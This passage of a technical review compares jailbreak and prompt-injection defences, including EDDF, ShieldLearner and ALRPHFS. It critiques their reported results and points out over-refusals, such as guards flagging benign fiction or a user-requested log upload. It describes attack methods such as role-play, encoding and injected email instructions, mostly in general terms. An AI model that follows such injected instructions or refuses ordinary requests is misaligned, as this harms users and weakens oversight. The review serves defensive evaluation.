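| LightGBM | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 0.990 | 54.9 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.7% | 0.984 | 53.2 ms |
| Five nearest neighbours | 91.2% | 96.3% | 86.0% | 0.969 | 88.7 ms |

The trained classifiers found about ten percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the nearest-neighbour search, which had the best precision. A better embedding could probably close much of the gap. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained the embedding model to move harmful and benign prompts apart, then judged new prompts by their distance to stored representative points. On WildGuardMix, this method was right 94.13% of the time, compared with 94.43% for a trained classifier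 on the same embeddings. A developer who wants to be able to inspect the stored examples may lose very little accuracy if there is enough labelled data to adapt the embedding model.

### How far to trust Reflex-Guard's scores

The training set is narrow. All 13,000 harmful prompts come from Anthropic's red-team data, which records people's attempts to get harmful answers from a model, and all 13,000 benign prompts come from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. A classifier could score well just by telling the two sources apart, as with JailbreakDB. The benign test prompts also come from AlpacaEval, so the scores are weak evidence of how the filter would treat other harmless prompts, especially hard benign examples.

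Ahmed and colleagues tried to make the test harder by taking its harmful prompts from collections other than those used in training: JailbreakBench, a DAN set and a set of Bengali prompts. They report that 56% of the 4,568 test prompts were harmful, but their accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with one another only if the share was about 51%, as in the full dataset. They may therefore have tested on a random sample of the full dataset, including the sources used in training, which would be a much easier test.

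The false positive figures are also inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.4% for logistic regression at the 0.25 threshold, but its precision and recall imply nearly 7%, assuming that 51% of the prompts were harmful. They also write that none of the 2,000 benign test prompts scored above 0.027 with HistGradientBoosting. That would mean no false positives at 0.25 and a precision of 100%, but they report 95.2%.

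Even a rate of 5.4% is too high for a filter that blocks prompts by itself when harmful prompts are rare. Ahmed and colleagues recommend using the filter to send uncertain cases to a person or a slower model, which is more realistic.

The threshold is a problem because different attacks get very different scores. HistGradientBoosting caught all 60 prompts in one jailbreak family, where the average score was 0.79. It missed all 60 in another family that wraps requests in an innocent-looking frame, where the average was 0.05. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches all 60 of these without flagging any benign prompts. But they also report that most of them scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the new threshold, so the proposed fix needs an independent test.

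The filter caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts when it embedded them as they were, and all 100 when the program decoded them first. An embedding model is unlikely to represent the meaning of encoded text. A pattern library would need the same decoding step, since it relies on the same embeddings.

Reflex-Guard's speed is more convincing, though its abstract combines results from two classifiers. It pairs HistGradientBoosting's 95.9% recall with LightGBM's time of 37.6 milliseconds, which covers only the embedding and classification steps. In a full run, HistGradientBoosting averaged 69.8 milliseconds, although another table in the paper gives 52.9, and about one prompt in a hundred took more than 460. The 255 milliseconds quoted for Llama Guard 2, a guard model from 2024, comes from earlier work on different hardware, so the exact ratio between the two systems' speeds isn't very informative.

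The embedding step took about 35 milliseconds, most of the total time for the fastest classifiers. A library that used the same small embedding model would need that time too, plus time for a search. In Class-RAG, the 8-billion-parameter model that processes the search results takes more computation than the embedding and search.

### Why a library needs both labels

Harmful examples are unpleasant to collect, and any collection of them is incomplete. An alternative is to store only safe examples and flag whatever looks different from them. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a simple version of this idea on models' answers, not on prompts. He averaged the embeddings of safe answers, then scored new answers by their cosine similarity to that average. An earlier detector for hidden misbehaviour in models had used the same score.

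The trouble is that the centre gives only a location. It shows where safe answers are on average, but not whether unsafe answers lie further away. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and a length of 1. The safe answers average (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and the unsafe ones average (0.6, 0.3). The average similarity of each group to the safe centre is then:

- Safe answers: (0.3×0.3 + 0.4×0.4) / 0.5 = 0.50
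- Unsafe answers: (0.6×0.3 + 0.3×0.4) / 0.5 = 0.60

The unsafe answers are more similar to the safe centre than the safe answers are. This can happen when the safe answers are spread out and the unsafe ones point more consistently in a nearby direction. A developer couldn't detect this from the safe examples alone, because the same safe answers could occur alongside unsafe answers that are either more or less similar to the centre than they are.

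If the developer has unsafe examples, they can subtract the unsafe average from the safe one, which gives (−0.3, 0.1), and score answers along that direction. Safe answers then score −0.05 on average and unsafe ones −0.15. With this method, the safe group always has the higher average score, because the gap between the two scores equals the squared distance between the safe and unsafe averages (here 0.10). Individual answers may still be hard to separate.

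Kadadekar compared the two scores on three datasets with four embedding models. On BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have human labels, he compared safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts so that the topic could not indicate the label. The safe centre had an AUC of 0.457 to 0.545, close to chance, while the safe-minus-unsafe direction had 0.588 to 0.738 on the same embeddings. On Aegis 2.0, which a panel of language models had labelled, the safe centre's AUC was 0.358 to 0.405, so it tended to rank unsafe answers as safer.

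The better score was still far from usable as a filter. With the threshold set to let through about 5% of unsafe answers, it accepted 15% to 26% of the safe answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and less than 10% of those in BeaverTails. Using the safe centre alone, the filter accepted no more than about 6% and 8% of safe answers, respectively.

Unlabelled data can sometimes take the place of unsafe examples. If a share π of an unlabelled collection is unsafe, and its safe part resembles the labelled safe answers, then:

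safe average − mixed average = π × (safe average − unsafe average)

The direction is right, but the signal shrinks with π, and random differences between the two samples can easily hide it. When only 5% of the unlabelled answers were unsafe, the AUC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. Using the same number of labelled unsafe answers (80 to 634, depending on the dataset) recovered most of the lost accuracy. If prompts behave similarly, ordinary traffic would be a poor substitute for labelled attacks, because at one harmful prompt in 10,000 the signal would be 500 times weaker than at 5%.

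These findings apply to a single average, not to every method that learns from safe examples. They may also understate how well a library of prompts would work. Safe and unsafe answers to the same question share a topic, so their averages are close together, but harmful prompts often differ from ordinary ones in topic as well.

Some libraries instead store only harmful examples. *RAR* (2025) adds documents that imitate harmful questions to the database a chatbot already searches for information. The system rejects a user's question if it matches these documents closely enough. Alanova and colleagues' filter, which also stores only unsafe prompts, did much better than guessing on some English test sets, so similarity to harmful entries does help identify unsafe prompts. But when a benign prompt closely resembles a harmful entry, the library has no safe entries to offset the match. The operator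 can only raise the similarity threshold or delete the harmful entry, and either change may let attacks through.

When library entries vote on how to label a prompt, the proportion of each label also matters. Lu and colleagues kept their library at 40,000 entries and changed the ratio between the most and least common of its four labels. F1 fell from 83.8 with equal numbers to 81.8 at two to one, 76.5 at four to one and 69.3 at eight to one. JailbreakDB has about two and a half benign prompts for every harmful one, so a developer who loaded all of it into a voting library would probably miss some attacks because benign entries outnumber harmful ones. Class-RAG avoids this by always retrieving equal numbers of benign and harmful entries.

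## Experiments with libraries of attack descriptions

Two jailbreaks can use the same method but share few words. For example, one might ask the model to play an amoral chemist and another to play a retired burglar. In a library of stored prompts, their embeddings may be far apart because they reflect the subject as well as the role-play. A single description of the method could match both.

People also use role-play, translation and hypothetical questions for harmless purposes, so a request can match an attack description in the library without being harmful. Something other than the library has to judge whether the request is harmful.

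### Catalogues made by hand

Researchers were sorting jailbreaks by method before anyone automated the work. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreaks from forums, code repositories and chat groups. Three researchers each drafted a set of categories, then merged their drafts through discussion into five categories and ten patterns. The "disguised intent" category, for instance, covers prompts that present the request as research or as a joke. Two people then used the scheme to label the prompts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, which is high. (Cohen's kappa is a version of the agreement score described earlier, for two judges.)

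Of the 448 prompts, 359 used role-play or simulations of another AI, while only ten used disguised intent. The catalogue was also incomplete from the start. When the same researchers asked 92 volunteers to write jailbreaks, some used methods it didn't contain.

*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents a larger scheme for prompt injections. It identifies six parts of an injected text that an attacker can change while the request stays the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation the model is told it is in, and the form of the answer. Each part defines a family of techniques, with 34 techniques in total.

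They then compared the scheme with 44 earlier ones, which had 1,488 categories in total. Of these, 779 fitted at least one of the six families, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the channel that carried the attack. No category required a seventh family, but the six are broad enough to fit most things, and the people who designed them also assigned the categories to them.

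PIAtlas also shows why a single label per attack is too crude. Among 4,663 attack templates, mostly from public benchmarks, only 38.3% belonged to a single family, and the median template combined three techniques.

A catalogue can help a detector even without a search. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) put a catalogue of seven attack families into the instructions for GPT-5. They tested it on 91 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which students had successfully jailbroken a small model. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks without the catalogue and 78.0% with it. The catalogue helped it catch 13 attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed two that it had caught before. All 91 conversations were attacks, so the test does not show whether the catalogue also made GPT-5 flag more harmless conversations.

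GPT-5 was much worse at naming the methods. Even with the catalogue, it identified an average of only 26% of the families that human labellers had assigned. A library of descriptions can still work with some wrong names, as long as the model describes similar attacks in similar terms.

### How EDDF works

The Essence-Driven Defense Framework (EDDF), published by Xiang and colleagues in 2025, uses a language model to write the descriptions. The known attacks come from *WildTeaming at Scale* and from forums and similar sites. For each attack, the model lists the strategies used, such as assigning a personality to the target model or telling it to ignore ethical rules. It then merges them into one sentence of at most 150 characters, called the attack essence. Since most attacks combine several techniques, a sentence can record more than a single family label can.

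A model then checks each entry four ways:

- The model that wrote the entry did not refuse the task.
- The listed strategies really occur in the attack.
- The sentence follows logically from those strategies.
- The sentence describes a general method, without details of the particular harm.

An embedding model converts each approved sentence into an embedding, and the library stores the original attack alongside it. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many entries failed the checks or how large the finished library was.

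When a new prompt arrives, a model describes it in the same way, with instructions not to assume that it is harmful or harmless. If at least one stored essence has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with this description, the program retrieves the five closest essences and their original attacks. If none does, the prompt goes to "direct classification", which the paper doesn't explain.

In the last step, a language model receives the new prompt, its description and the five retrieved attacks, and judges whether the prompt is harmful. It is told to use the known disguises to work out what the user is really asking, and then to judge that question. It is also told not to call a prompt harmful merely because it shares a strategy with an attack. EDDF needs this warning because its library contains no harmless entries. The safe examples in Class-RAG partly serve the same purpose.

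ShieldLearner and ALRPHFS also store descriptions, and they improve them by generating hard cases.

### The main results

The test had an "original" set of known attacks and a second set of the same attacks rewritten with eight jailbreak methods, including ciphers, translation, reversed text and nested stories. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and from ordinary instructions disguised with similar methods, so nearly all were hard benign examples. The attacks targeted Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba.

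| Defence | ASR, original attacks | ASR, rewritten attacks | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDF | 5.82% | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Defense Prompt (adds a safety instruction) | 9.93% | 60.51% | 19.75% |
| Intention Analysis (states the user's intent first) | 12.58% | 25.41% | 34.89% |
| Embedding classifier | 36.40% | 44.69% | 12.27% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a guard model) | 55.00% | 42.40% | 8.30% |
| Guard Few-shot (a guard model with sample attacks) | 71.47% | 80.26% | 1.90% |

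EDDF was the only defence in the table with low rates in all three columns. Xiang and colleagues say it lowers the ASR by at least 20% compared with existing methods. Its lead over the next best defence was 19.7 percentage points on the rewritten attacks but only 4.1 on the original attacks.

The table has no row for Qwen-Plus without a defence, so it doesn't show how many attacks the model refuses unaided. The Guard Few-shot row allows a rough estimate. Since adding a guard model can't make more attacks succeed, presumably about 80% or more of the rewritten attacks would have worked against the unprotected model.

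The embedding classifier is a trained detector rather than a searchable library, so its scores are not conclusive evidence of whether descriptions make better library entries than prompts. The ablations provide stronger but still incomplete evidence.

### What the descriptions contribute

Xiang and colleagues tested removing the descriptions from the library alone, from the processing of new prompts alone, and from both. In a separate test, they kept the descriptions but replaced the final verdict with a simple similarity threshold. The attack success rates (ASRs) are for the rewritten attacks.

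| Library entries searched | Form of the new prompt | Who decides | ASR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Description | Model | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Attack prompts | Description | Model | 15.24% | 10.80% |
| Descriptions | Original wording | Model | 21.66% | 9.40% |
| Attack prompts | Original wording | Model | 21.55% | 22.07% |
| Descriptions | Description | Threshold | 35.41% | 36.29% |

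The first and fourth rows give the fairest comparison between a library of descriptions and a library of prompts, since both use the same known attacks and have a model decide whether a prompt is harmful. With descriptions, about a quarter as many attacks succeeded and the system flagged a tenth as many harmless prompts. This is the paper's best evidence for storing attack methods instead of wording.

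Storing descriptions did not lower the ASR when the program searched with the new prompt's original wording, probably because a one-sentence summary of a method is very different from a full prompt. Describing the new prompt helped even when the library contained full attacks, but some of this benefit may not come from retrieval. The model that gives the verdict also reads the description, which could help it recognize a disguised harmful request.

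The threshold did badly because the harmless test prompts used many of the same disguises as the attacks. More than a third of the harmless prompts were similar enough to a stored attack to trigger a false alarm.

Xiang and colleagues report no test of the final model without a library, so it is hard to say how much of the protection comes from the stored attacks and how much from asking a capable model to look for a hidden question. When they raised the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, fewer prompts should have qualified for retrieved examples, yet the ASR rose only to 11.88% and the FPR to 3.26%. This suggests that the model may provide much of the protection, but the evidence is weak because it depends on what happens during direct classification.

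### Settings, models and cost

The headline scores may be optimistic. The FPR was 2.18% with five retrieved entries, but 7.55% with three and 10.21% with seven, and the ASR was above 9% with either three or seven. Changing the similarity threshold to 0.4 or 0.6 also worsened the results, though less, with ASRs of 10.12% and 10.27%. (Xiang and colleagues write that a threshold of 0.4 lowers the ASR, which contradicts their own table.) Such an isolated best setting could be partly luck, and they don't mention using separate data to choose the settings. If they chose them on the test prompts, an ASR of 9 or 10% is probably a better estimate of how EDDF would do on new prompts of the same kind.

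The system also needs a strong model. The ASR was 25.93% and the FPR 17.17% with Llama 3.1 8B, and 24.67% and 12.73% with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The ASR more than quadrupled, though Xiang and colleagues call these increases slight. The smaller models may have written worse descriptions, given worse verdicts, or both.

EDDF normally makes two model calls for each prompt before the protected model starts its answer, compared with one in Class-RAG. The second call can be long because it includes the full text of five attacks. Five DAN prompts of average length would add about 13,400 characters. The EDDF paper gives no timings or prices.

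Building the library takes at least two model calls per known attack, one to describe it and one to check the entry. The developer makes these calls only once for each attack, so they matter much less than the computation needed for screening.

### Whether EDDF recognises new methods

Xiang and colleagues built EDDF's library from the original attacks, so the 5.82% ASR in their main test is for attacks whose essences the library already contained. The test therefore doesn't establish their claim that EDDF can match unknown attacks using limited known data. The rewritten attacks derive from the same prompts, so the similar ASR on those, 5.71%, shows that EDDF tolerates heavy rewording of known attacks. This is useful because attackers often reuse old prompts.

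Some of the rewriting added a new disguise, such as putting a role-play prompt into Morse code. EDDF handled most of these changes, but the instructions to its models may have helped. They give translation, encryption and flipped words as examples of strategies to look for, and Morse code as an example of something to decode. All four occur in the rewritten attacks. The paper doesn't report which entries the program retrieved, so a correct verdict could have come from the instructions instead of the library.

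A stricter test would remove every entry for one method, such as role-play, and then measure how many role-play attacks get through. Xiang and colleagues did not run this test. They write in their limitations section that EDDF can't defend against attacks whose essence isn't already in the library.

The EDDF experiments did include two programs that revise an attack until it works. GPTFuzzer alters attack templates and keeps the successful ones, while PAIR has a language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. Against Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, GPTFuzzer succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and never with EDDF. But it started from attacks in the same dataset, so this too is mainly a test of variations on known attacks. PAIR succeeded only 12% of the time without a defence, which left few successful attacks for EDDF to prevent.

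### When ordinary embeddings are enough

A developer doesn't always need descriptions to find attacks that use the same method. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) stored harmful prompts in their original wording, each with a refusal. They added examples of one new attack to collections of up to 50,000 other entries and checked whether the four closest matches to a fresh prompt used the same attack. For two of the three attacks they tried, 8 to 16 added examples were enough for nearly perfect retrieval. Prompts produced by one attack probably share a lot of wording, which makes them easy to match.

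The examples need to show the attack they are meant to stop. Without a defence, the Skeleton Key attack succeeded 53.4% of the time on average across three small models. Giving the models fixed examples of a different jailbreak lowered this to 42.5%, which was no better than the 40.6% with generic examples.

Matching is much harder when two people word the same method differently. Damianakis and Psounis grouped their 4,663 templates using an embedding model instructed to represent how an attack is built. Within a benchmark, 98% of pairs with the same set of techniques ended up in the same group. Across benchmarks only 0.3% did, compared with 15% of random pairs, so the groups reflected each benchmark's style more than the attack method. They didn't try embedding written descriptions, which should help most in this case.

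A library of attack descriptions can only help if it covers the methods that attackers use, and public benchmarks may be a poor source for these. PIAtlas compares the benchmarks with 4,000 templates from a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Some form of obfuscation appeared in 69% of the contest templates but in only 5% of those from the benchmarks. A library built from the benchmarks would therefore have few descriptions of obfuscation, which people often used against a working defence.

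### Attack descriptions for agents

*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with EDDF, applies attack descriptions to agents. It uses four libraries, one each for the user's request, the agent's plan, its actions and the results that its tools return. The agent triggers a check only when it detects something suspicious. Spider-Sense then compares a description of the suspicious material with the relevant library. If the match is close, it issues a warning immediately. Otherwise, it sends the case to a model along with the nearest entries.

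On their own benchmark, with Qwen-Max as the agent's model, 11.9% of attacks in the user's request succeeded, compared with 60.0% for the model alone. The FPR fell from 50.7% to 5.9%. A library of attacks can't explain the drop in FPR, because extra warnings don't make an agent refuse less. The new instructions probably led the agent to wait for the result of a check instead of refusing on its own suspicion. Planning was the weakest stage, with an ASR of 20.0% and an FPR of 16.7%. The FPRs are imprecise because the benchmark has only 153 hard benign prompts across the four stages.

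Checking only when the agent is suspicious saves time, but an attack the agent doesn't notice never reaches the library. The average task still took 8% longer with Qwen-Max and 37% longer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When the researchers turned off the agent's ability to request checks on its actions, the attack success rate rose by 29.9 percentage points.

As with EDDF, similarity alone was not enough, and precision fell sharply without the model's analysis of unclear cases. Removing the quick similarity check against the library mainly made the system slower and left safety largely intact.

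In one of the printed logs, a general description matched ordinary work. A user asked an agent to upload the day's system logs to cloud storage for archiving. The closest entry described an attacker tricking an agent into exposing keys. Its similarity was only 0.46, so the case went to a model, which classified the upload as "Probably Harmful". The agent then asked the user for more details about the storage location. The paper presents this as a successful interception of an attack hidden in a tool's description, but the user had requested the upload that triggered the warning.

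## Refining a library with self-generated hard cases

A library built from published attacks stops improving once it blocks them, because more copies of an attack it already catches give the developer nothing to fix. Two systems from 2025, ShieldLearner for chat prompts and ALRPHFS for agents, use a language model to make the blocked attacks harder to detect. When a harder version gets through, the system revises its library. Both systems store written descriptions of attacks, and neither changes the weights of the model that gives the verdicts.

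### How ShieldLearner learns

*ShieldLearner* (Ni, Wang and Wang, 2025) divides what the system learns between a library, called the Pattern Atlas, and a list of rules. Each Atlas entry names a type of attack, explains it and gives a typical example. The instructions for writing entries also call for steps to check whether a new prompt uses the attack. The rules are general advice, such as working out what the user wants before judging the wording. The program searches the Atlas for entries that resemble a new prompt but gives the model the whole list of rules every time.

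To fill the Atlas, Ni and colleagues took 1,405 jailbreak templates from a DAN dataset and 5,000 prompts from JailbreakV, another public collection. They dropped prompts that shared their first and last 20 characters with another prompt, then removed other close rewordings, which left 858. The character test catches a template reused around different requests, but it misses a copy with a new first word. They added 300 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak so that the system would not learn from jailbreaks alone.

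Ni and colleagues refine the rules with a separate set of 100 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, which they picked by hand because the prompts' purpose is hidden. Many other harmful prompts in the dataset were so obvious that the model caught them without any learned rules.

Training takes the prompts one at a time:

1. The model judges the prompt using the current rules and Atlas.
2. It writes a candidate entry for the Atlas, and a "critic" checks whether the entry is useful and general enough to keep.
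3. If the model missed an attack, it adds or changes a rule and judges the same prompt again. It keeps the change if it now catches the attack, and gives up after three tries.
4. If the model caught the attack, it writes harder versions. When one keeps the harmful purpose and gets past the defence, the system treats it as a missed attack and learns from it.

In the last step, the self-attack, the attacker sees the current rules and patterns, so it can target their gaps. But the same model (GPT-4o in the main experiment) serves as attacker, critic and judge, so the loop only covers attacks that this model can invent. If the model is wrong about what counts as harmful, it is unlikely to catch the mistake in another role.

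Step 3 is also weak because it tests a new rule only on the attack that prompted it, so a rule that flagged every prompt would pass. The printed algorithm also reverses this test. It keeps a change when the second check finds *no* risk, which would mean that the attack still gets through. The paper's text describes the sensible version, which Ni and colleagues presumably ran.

When a new prompt arrives, the search combines embedding similarity with BM25, a standard keyword score that gives rare words more weight:

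score = 0.7 × embedding similarity + 0.3 × keyword score

The program retrieves up to five entries with a combined score of at least 0.5. An entry with an embedding similarity of 0.6 and a keyword score of 0.2 gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 and falls short. With a keyword score of 0.4, it would get 0.54 and qualify. An entry whose embedding is only moderately close to the prompt's can therefore still qualify if it shares a distinctive word with the prompt.

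ShieldLearner searches its library using the prompt's original wording, which worked badly in the EDDF ablation when the entries were one-sentence descriptions. ShieldLearner's entries also include an example, which may make them easier to match, but Ni and colleagues did not test any other kind of query.

### ShieldLearner's results

Ni and colleagues built easy tests by applying five known attack methods to requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. The attack success rate (ASR) against ShieldLearner was 0% with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. The library contributed little to this result, since the system still blocked nearly every attack when they removed the Atlas, the learned rules or both. They conclude that these benchmarks are somewhat outdated.

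They then built a hard test from 483 harmful prompts with a disguised purpose (from WildJailbreak and JailbreakV) and 210 harmless prompts (from WildJailbreak). The scores below are for GPT-4o.

| Defence | ASR | FPR | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.47% | 18.09% | 1.88 |
| Intention Analysis (states the user's intent first) | 54.87% | 32.86% | 4.26 |
| In-context demonstrations (adds sample jailbreaks to the prompt) | 42.44% | 27.12% | 3.07 |
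| G4D (several agents and Wikipedia searches) | 39.75% | 17.62% | 8.06 |
| ShieldLearner | 11.81% | 11.62% | 2.96 |

With ShieldLearner, GPT-4o refused fewer harmless prompts than it did with no defence. A filter in front of an unchanged model can only add refusals, so ShieldLearner's analysis must at least partly replace the model's own decision to refuse. With GPT-3.5, the attack success rate was 28.16% and the false positive rate was 20.95%, so the method depends heavily on the model that applies it.

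The comparison favours ShieldLearner in two ways. Ni and colleagues chose test prompts that are difficult for basic intent detectors, which handicaps Intention Analysis. They also drew the training and test prompts from the same collections and selected both for concealed purpose, while the other defences received no training on such prompts. They do not mention checking whether the two sets overlap. The results are good evidence that learning from concealed attacks helps against similar ones, but weaker evidence that it helps against new kinds of attack.

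### What each part of ShieldLearner adds

Ni and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the hard test with GPT-4o.

| Version | ASR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.81% | 11.62% |
| No self-attack | 13.76% | 17.62% |
| No pattern retrieval | 16.77% | 27.62% |
| No rules | 22.36% | 20.48% |

The paper's text gives the ASR without rules as 27.62%, but its table gives 22.36%. The table is almost certainly right, because 108 of the 483 prompts is 22.36%, while no whole number of prompts gives 27.62%. The figure in the text matches the FPR in the table row above. The headline FPR of 11.62% has a similar but smaller problem, since 24 false alarms among 210 prompts would be 11.43% and 25 would be 11.90%.

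Removing the self-attack let through only about nine more harmful prompts, which could easily be chance. It also caused 12 or 13 more false alarms, a more suggestive difference but still a small one. Practising on harder attacks seems more likely to raise the false positive rate than lower it, and Ni and colleagues do not explain why it fell.

The library of attack patterns made a clearer difference. Without pattern retrieval, 24 more attacks got through and the model refused 33 or 34 more harmless prompts, so the library's main benefit was fewer false alarms.

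Ni and colleagues suggest that this is because the retrieved patterns may include harmless examples. But their entry format has no label field, and the printed instructions ask only for attack patterns, so it is unclear how the model would recognise a harmless entry. Another possible explanation is that the checking steps give the model specific features to look for, which may make it less likely to refuse on a vague suspicion.

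Retrieved patterns can also cause false alarms. Ni and colleagues give two examples of prompts that the model flagged only when it had patterns. One asks for a story about a vet who ends a pregnancy that endangers a dog. The other asks for a scene from a crime novel in which a man considers bribing the police and then decides to do the right thing. Ni and colleagues present these as detections, but many services would want to answer both. One of the risks the model reported, "Ethical implications in fiction", is broad enough to apply to a large share of novels.

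The rules had the largest effect on attack success rate (ASR), and Ni and colleagues tested how this effect grew with the number of training prompts. When they increased the training set from 10 concealed attacks to 100, ASR fell from 65.52% to 14.29% for GPT-4o and from 58.87% to 26.71% for GPT-3.5. However, the false positive rate rose from 20.48% to 30.48% for GPT-3.5, and by less for GPT-4o.

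A rising FPR is to be expected, since all 100 training prompts are harmful and the test for accepting a rule never includes a harmless one. For example, one learned rule is to look out for illegal activities, but also for "sensitive sociological discussions" and "controversial narratives", which plenty of harmless prompts contain.

With ten training prompts, GPT-4o did far worse than the 22.36% it reached with the Atlas and no rules, so this experiment probably left out the Atlas. If so, the Atlas may explain much of the difference between GPT-3.5's false positive rate of 30.48% here and 20.95% in the full system. That would fit the ablation, where the library mainly reduced false alarms.

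The 14.29% is also a hint about how much these scores vary. It is 2.48 points away from both the full system's ASR and the ASR without retrieval. Unless the setup differed in some other way, repeated runs can change the result by more than the 1.95-point difference between the versions with and without self-attack.

### How ALRPHFS builds and thins its library

*ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) applies a similar loop to agents. Xiang also led the work on EDDF. The method starts from R-Judge, a public set of 569 agent interactions labelled safe or unsafe. A model reads each unsafe interaction and a note on what went wrong, then reduces the interaction to a one-sentence pattern. The safe interactions supply harmless cases for training.

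The library holds patterns for user requests and for agent actions. A request pattern combines the method with the intent behind it. An action pattern combines the source of the threat with what the agent did. For example, in one interaction the agent follows instructions in an email to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. The entry describes an agent following injected instructions from a third party to perform unauthorized access.

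Some entries describe accidents. In one case, a user asked an agent to text the details of a party to the guests. The file with the details also contained an insult and a Social Security number, and the agent sent everything. The resulting pattern covers passing on sensitive content without checking it.

Interactions often go wrong in the same way, so the first library contains many near-copies. Xiang and colleagues remove them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions among the embeddings. The developer sets a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. A pattern with enough neighbours within that distance belongs to a dense region, and the algorithm joins overlapping regions into one cluster. Patterns far from any dense region become outliers. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN does not require the developer to choose the number of clusters.

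From each cluster the program keeps several medoids. A medoid is a real member of the cluster, whereas an average of the embeddings would not correspond to any written pattern. The program chooses them in two steps:

- The first medoid is the pattern with the smallest total distance to all the others in the cluster.
- Each further medoid is the pattern that lies farthest from its nearest medoid so far.

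Suppose that each embedding is a single number and a cluster contains 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9. Their total distances to the other numbers are 17, 14, 12, 13 and 28, so the first medoid is 3, which has the smallest total. The second is 9, the number farthest from 3. Of the rest, 0 is 3 away from its nearest medoid, 1 is 2 away and 4 is 1 away, so the third medoid is 0. If the program stops there, it drops 1 and 4, each of which is only 1 away from an entry it keeps.

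Class-RAG's method of keeping only the example at the centre of each cluster would have kept 3 and lost 9. The medoid method preserves unusual members, which suits a library meant to cover rare attacks, but it would also preserve a badly written pattern if its embedding lay far from the rest. Xiang and colleagues describe how they choose representatives within clusters but not what they do with outliers, some of which may be the only record of a rare attack.

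### Attack, revise, test again

After thinning the library, the system runs repeated rounds of attack and repair offline. GPT-4o plays the attacker:

1. The system picks harmful interactions to start from. In the first round it picks at random, and later it mixes attacks that succeeded in the previous round with fresh samples.
2. The attacker writes new versions, discards any that are unrealistic or have lost their harmful intent, and turns the rest into full agent interactions.
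3. The current defence judges each interaction.
4. For each attack that got through, a model works out why. It then either revises one existing pattern or adds a new one.
5. The system tests the revised library on new and earlier attacks. If the revision made the defence worse, the system restores the previous version, which is called a rollback.
6. The results steer the next round towards attacks that worked and away from those that the defence always stopped.

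Back-testing may only partly fix one of ShieldLearner's weaknesses, which is that it never checks whether a new rule has broken something that used to work. In the printed algorithm, the back-test uses the dataset of harmful interactions, so it would detect a revision that missed more attacks but not one that flagged more harmless actions.

The loop relies on hard benign examples to address false alarms. In one, an agent reads an email that tells it to retrieve and send stored passwords. Instead of obeying, the agent warns the user and asks what to do, but the defence flags it because its behaviour resembles a stored pattern.

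Before the revision, the pattern covered "following" injected instructions "to handle sensitive information requests", which could include reporting them. The revised version covers "executing" such instructions to share sensitive information, "rather than merely reporting the content". The smart-lock pattern in the paper's appendix ends with the same exception.

The new wording is clearer to a reader, but it may not help the similarity search. Frias found that embeddings often handle negation and opposites poorly. A pattern that mentions reporting could even lie closer to a description of an agent that reports something. The exception should work better when a model reads and applies the pattern.

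ALRPHFS has a stage of each kind. It first describes the new request or action, then searches with a combined embedding and keyword score like ShieldLearner's. Xiang and colleagues set the cutoff for immediate blocking at 0.7 in their preprint. Below that, a model examines the case along with any similar patterns. If the model is unsure, the agent may take reversible actions, such as looking something up, but the system investigates before allowing irreversible ones.

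### What the ALRPHFS ablations show

The main ablations use two test sets. TrustAgent covers agents that cause harm by mistake, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. Xiang and colleagues removed test cases that duplicated those in R-Judge. On TrustAgent, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, ALRPHFS had an ASR of 21.79% and an FPR of 21.74%. AGrail, which writes safety checks while the agent works, had an ASR of 40.00% and an FPR of 36.73%, though AGrail was more accurate on healthcare and web tasks.

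| Version | TrustAgent ASR | TrustAgent FPR | ASB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 21.79% | 21.74% | 79.38% |
| No deduplication | 30.77% | 26.09% | 63.75% |
| No adversarial learning | 34.62% | 34.78% | 63.75% |
| No model analysis | 52.12% | 11.32% | 39.38% |

In the preprint, the paragraph with the heading for the test without model analysis ("slow thinking" in the paper) describes the test without deduplication instead. The version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 corrects this, and the table is the same in both versions.

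Reporting the TrustAgent results to two decimal places makes them look more solid than they are. The first three FPRs exactly match 5, 6 and 8 false alarms among 23 harmless cases, although 11.32% doesn't fit that total. If the harmless set was that small, deduplication prevented one false alarm and adversarial learning three.

The ASB results are stronger evidence. The scores are consistent with a total of 160 cases, of which the full system got 127 right and each of the two reduced versions got 102. That gap of 25 cases is much larger than the difference of four between this run of the full system and the one in the paper's main results, which scored 81.88%, or 131 cases. However, accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so the ASB figures do not show which of the two increased in the reduced versions.

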